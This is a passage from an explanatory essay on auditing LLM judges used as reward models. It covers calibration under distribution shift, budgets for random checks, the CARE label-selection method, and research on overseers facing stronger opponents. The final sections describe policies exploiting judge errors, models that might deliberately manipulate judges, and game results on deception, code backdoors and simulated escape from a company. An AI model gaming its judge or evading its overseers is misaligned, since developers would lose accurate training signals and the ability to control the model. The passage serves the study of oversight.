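Over-optimisation isn't inevitable in a short training run. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems, using a much larger judge that estimated the probability that each answer was correct. They calibrated the judge on 1,024 labelled answers from other models and then left it unchanged. They work for FuturixAI, which built the judge.

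Over 100 training steps, the judge's average score stayed four to six percentage points below the policy's true accuracy, with no sign that the policy was learning to exploit the judge's errors. The policy's score on a separate test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for a policy trained on the correct answers.

The judge did worse when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the original model usually got wrong. Its average predicted chance of a correct answer was 28%, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The change in problems hurt the judge's calibration more than 100 steps of training had. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about 100 labelled answers to hard problems, which would cost $500 in the running case, but they did not test this. With labels on 100 randomly chosen answers, the standard error of a 17% pass rate is 3.8 points, so an 11-point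 overestimate would usually be noticeable.

### Why some checks must be random

People who review only the judge's low-confidence verdicts will never find its high-confidence mistakes, such as rating invented quotations 99% likely to be good.

Random checks can find any kind of mistake that is common enough. If the judge is wrong about 1% of answers, the chance that 300 random checks find no mistake is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A developer who finds none can therefore be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. In general, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of random checks. Suppose the developer can afford 300 checks, or $1,500, and uses 200 of them on doubtful verdicts. If the other 100 are random and find no mistake, the developer can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3%.

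Rare mistakes are much harder to find. If a mistake occurs in 1 answer in 1,000, 300 random checks will miss it 74% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a developer needs about 3,000 checks, which would cost $15,000.

Training can make the same mistake easier to find by making it more common. If it comes to affect 1 answer in 20, then 60 random checks of the new answers, costing $300, have a 95% chance of including an example of it. This is a reason to save some random checks for outputs produced during training instead of using them all beforehand. These checks need to be frequent, because a developer who finds the problem late may have to go back to an earlier version of the model.

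A developer can also check the highest-scoring answers, because training will make mistakes among them more common. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends tracking answers that have unusually high scores but little independent support. Suppose the 1-in-1,000 mistake occurs only among the 1% of answers with the highest scores. It then affects one in ten of those answers, and 30 random checks among them have a 96% chance of finding it. But a mistake with an ordinary score can still matter, so these checks can't replace random checks of all the answers.

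The severity of errors also changes the allocation. Suppose 1% of a model's answers recommend drug doses, and the judge is wrong about 1% of those and 10% of the rest. Under Angelopoulos and colleagues' square-root rule, only about one check in 300 would go to an answer that recommends a dose.

Suppose a wrong dose does 100 times as much harm as another mistake, and the developer wants to estimate the total harm. An answer's chance of being checked should then be proportional to the harm a mistake would do multiplied by the square root of the error rate. This is 100 × √0.01 = 10 for a dose and √0.10 ≈ 0.32 for any other answer. About 73 of the 300 checks now go to doses. The developer should still choose at random among the doses, so that confident verdicts are as likely to be checked as doubtful ones. Even if all 73 checks find no mistake, they rule out only error rates above about 4%, so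 a developer who needs more assurance about doses will have to buy more checks.

### When a model's own confidence picks the labels

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that acts as its own judge. The model answers each maths problem several times, and training treats its most common answer as correct and rewards every attempt that gave it. The model's performance improved at first but later collapsed. Before the collapse, the majority answers had become less and less accurate, and each wrong majority made the same mistake more likely next time. When the researchers left out the problems with wrong majority answers, training remained stable.

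Wang and colleagues then asked which problems were worth a correct label. The training method, GRPO, takes the reward for each attempt at a problem, subtracts the average for that problem and divides by the standard deviation. They calculate these numbers once with rewards based on the majority answer and once with rewards based on the correct answer. The distance between the two sets of numbers, called the corrective advantage gap, measures how much a correct label would change the training signal.

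Suppose seven of eight attempts answer 12 and one answers 15, which is correct. If the majority answer is used as the label, the seven wrong attempts each get an advantage of 0.38 and the correct one gets −2.65. The correct label reverses all the signs, so the gap between the two sets of advantages is about 5.7. The gap is also 5.7 if the vote is five to three and the three are right. A rule that favors divided votes would select the five-to-three problem, even though the seven-to-one mistake distorts training just as much. If none of the eight attempts is right, the gap is 2.8, or zero if they all give the same wrong answer, because eight equal rewards give GRPO no training signal.

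A developer can't calculate the gap without the correct answer. Wang and colleagues' method, CARE, therefore uses two small classifiers, which take in the model's internal activations, the lengths of its attempts and how its answers are divided. One classifier estimates whether the majority answer is correct. CARE trains the model on the majority answers most likely to be correct, giving less weight to the less certain ones. The other classifier predicts the gap for the remaining problems. CARE requests labels for those with the largest predicted gaps and drops the rest. Each new label also helps train the classifiers.

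The table shows average scores on six maths tests for Qwen models of three sizes. Every method except those in the first and last rows had correct labels for 20% of the problems.

| How the labels were chosen | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correct labels | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| At random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| By how divided the answers were | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
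| By the model's average probability for its answers | 22.2% | 32.7% | 36.2% |
| By the true corrective advantage gap | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| Correct labels for every problem | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

The two rules based on the model's own uncertainty were hardly better than random choice, and for the smallest model they were slightly worse. CARE came within about one point of full labelling for the smallest and largest models, and within about four points for the middle one.

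However, CARE's lead comes partly from dropping unreliable majority answers, which the other methods kept. Even choosing labels by the true gap didn't help the smallest model, presumably because too many wrong majority answers remained. The other methods improved when the researchers trained them on only their labelled 20%, although this meant throwing away most of the data. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, too, targeted corrections alone barely helped. But selection also seems to matter, because CARE did worse when random choice replaced its second classifier.

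All the labels came from existing answer keys, and every problem had one correct answer. People disagree on questions of taste, so the classifiers would have a much less definite target to learn there.

### Do stronger models make the problem worse?

The little direct evidence in Gao and colleagues' experiments doesn't suggest that a stronger policy finds more of a judge's weaknesses. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true score after moving about the same distance from their starting points, and the gap between the judge's score and the true score was also about the same. But Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, and they warn that the pattern may not hold once models are capable enough to manipulate a judge deliberately.

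Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied deliberate deception through games between an overseer and an opponent that tries to get past it. They gave each model separate ratings for the two roles, using the Elo system from chess. With ratings E_G for the overseer and E_H for the opponent, the overseer's chance of winning is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

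If the opponent's rating is 400 points higher, this is 1/11, or about 9%. The researchers then related these ratings to the models' general ability, measured by Chatbot Arena ratings. In their model, game ratings stay flat until a system is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line and level off once it plays as well as the game allows.

They also estimated how often oversight succeeds when a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. With a 400-point gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final opponent, and the best number of steps, the estimates are 13.5% in Mafia (a game of hidden roles), 10.0% in finding backdoors in code, 9.4% in a simulated escape from a company, and 51.7% in debate, where a judge who guesses would be right half the time. The success rates are lower for larger gaps.

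The usual reply is that judges improve too. In three of the four games, greater general ability raised the overseer's rating faster than the opponent's. For example, an overseer that starts 200 game points behind has a 24% chance of winning. If both sides then gain 400 points of general ability, and each of those points adds 0.8 game points for the overseer and 0.3 for the opponent, the overseer closes the gap and has a 50% chance of winning. A judge may therefore keep up with the policy if the developer upgrades both, but an old judge falls further behind as the policy improves.

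Finding backdoors was the exception, because the opponent's rating rose faster. But stronger models were just more likely to write backdoors that worked, not better at hiding them.

These estimates are a weak basis for setting a budget because the researchers prompted now-obsolete models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to play simple games and did not train any model against an overseer. A better judge may also make different mistakes, so the developer has to pay for new checks after each upgrade. In the running example, 200 random checks on each of three successive judges would cost $3,000, nearly a third of the budget.
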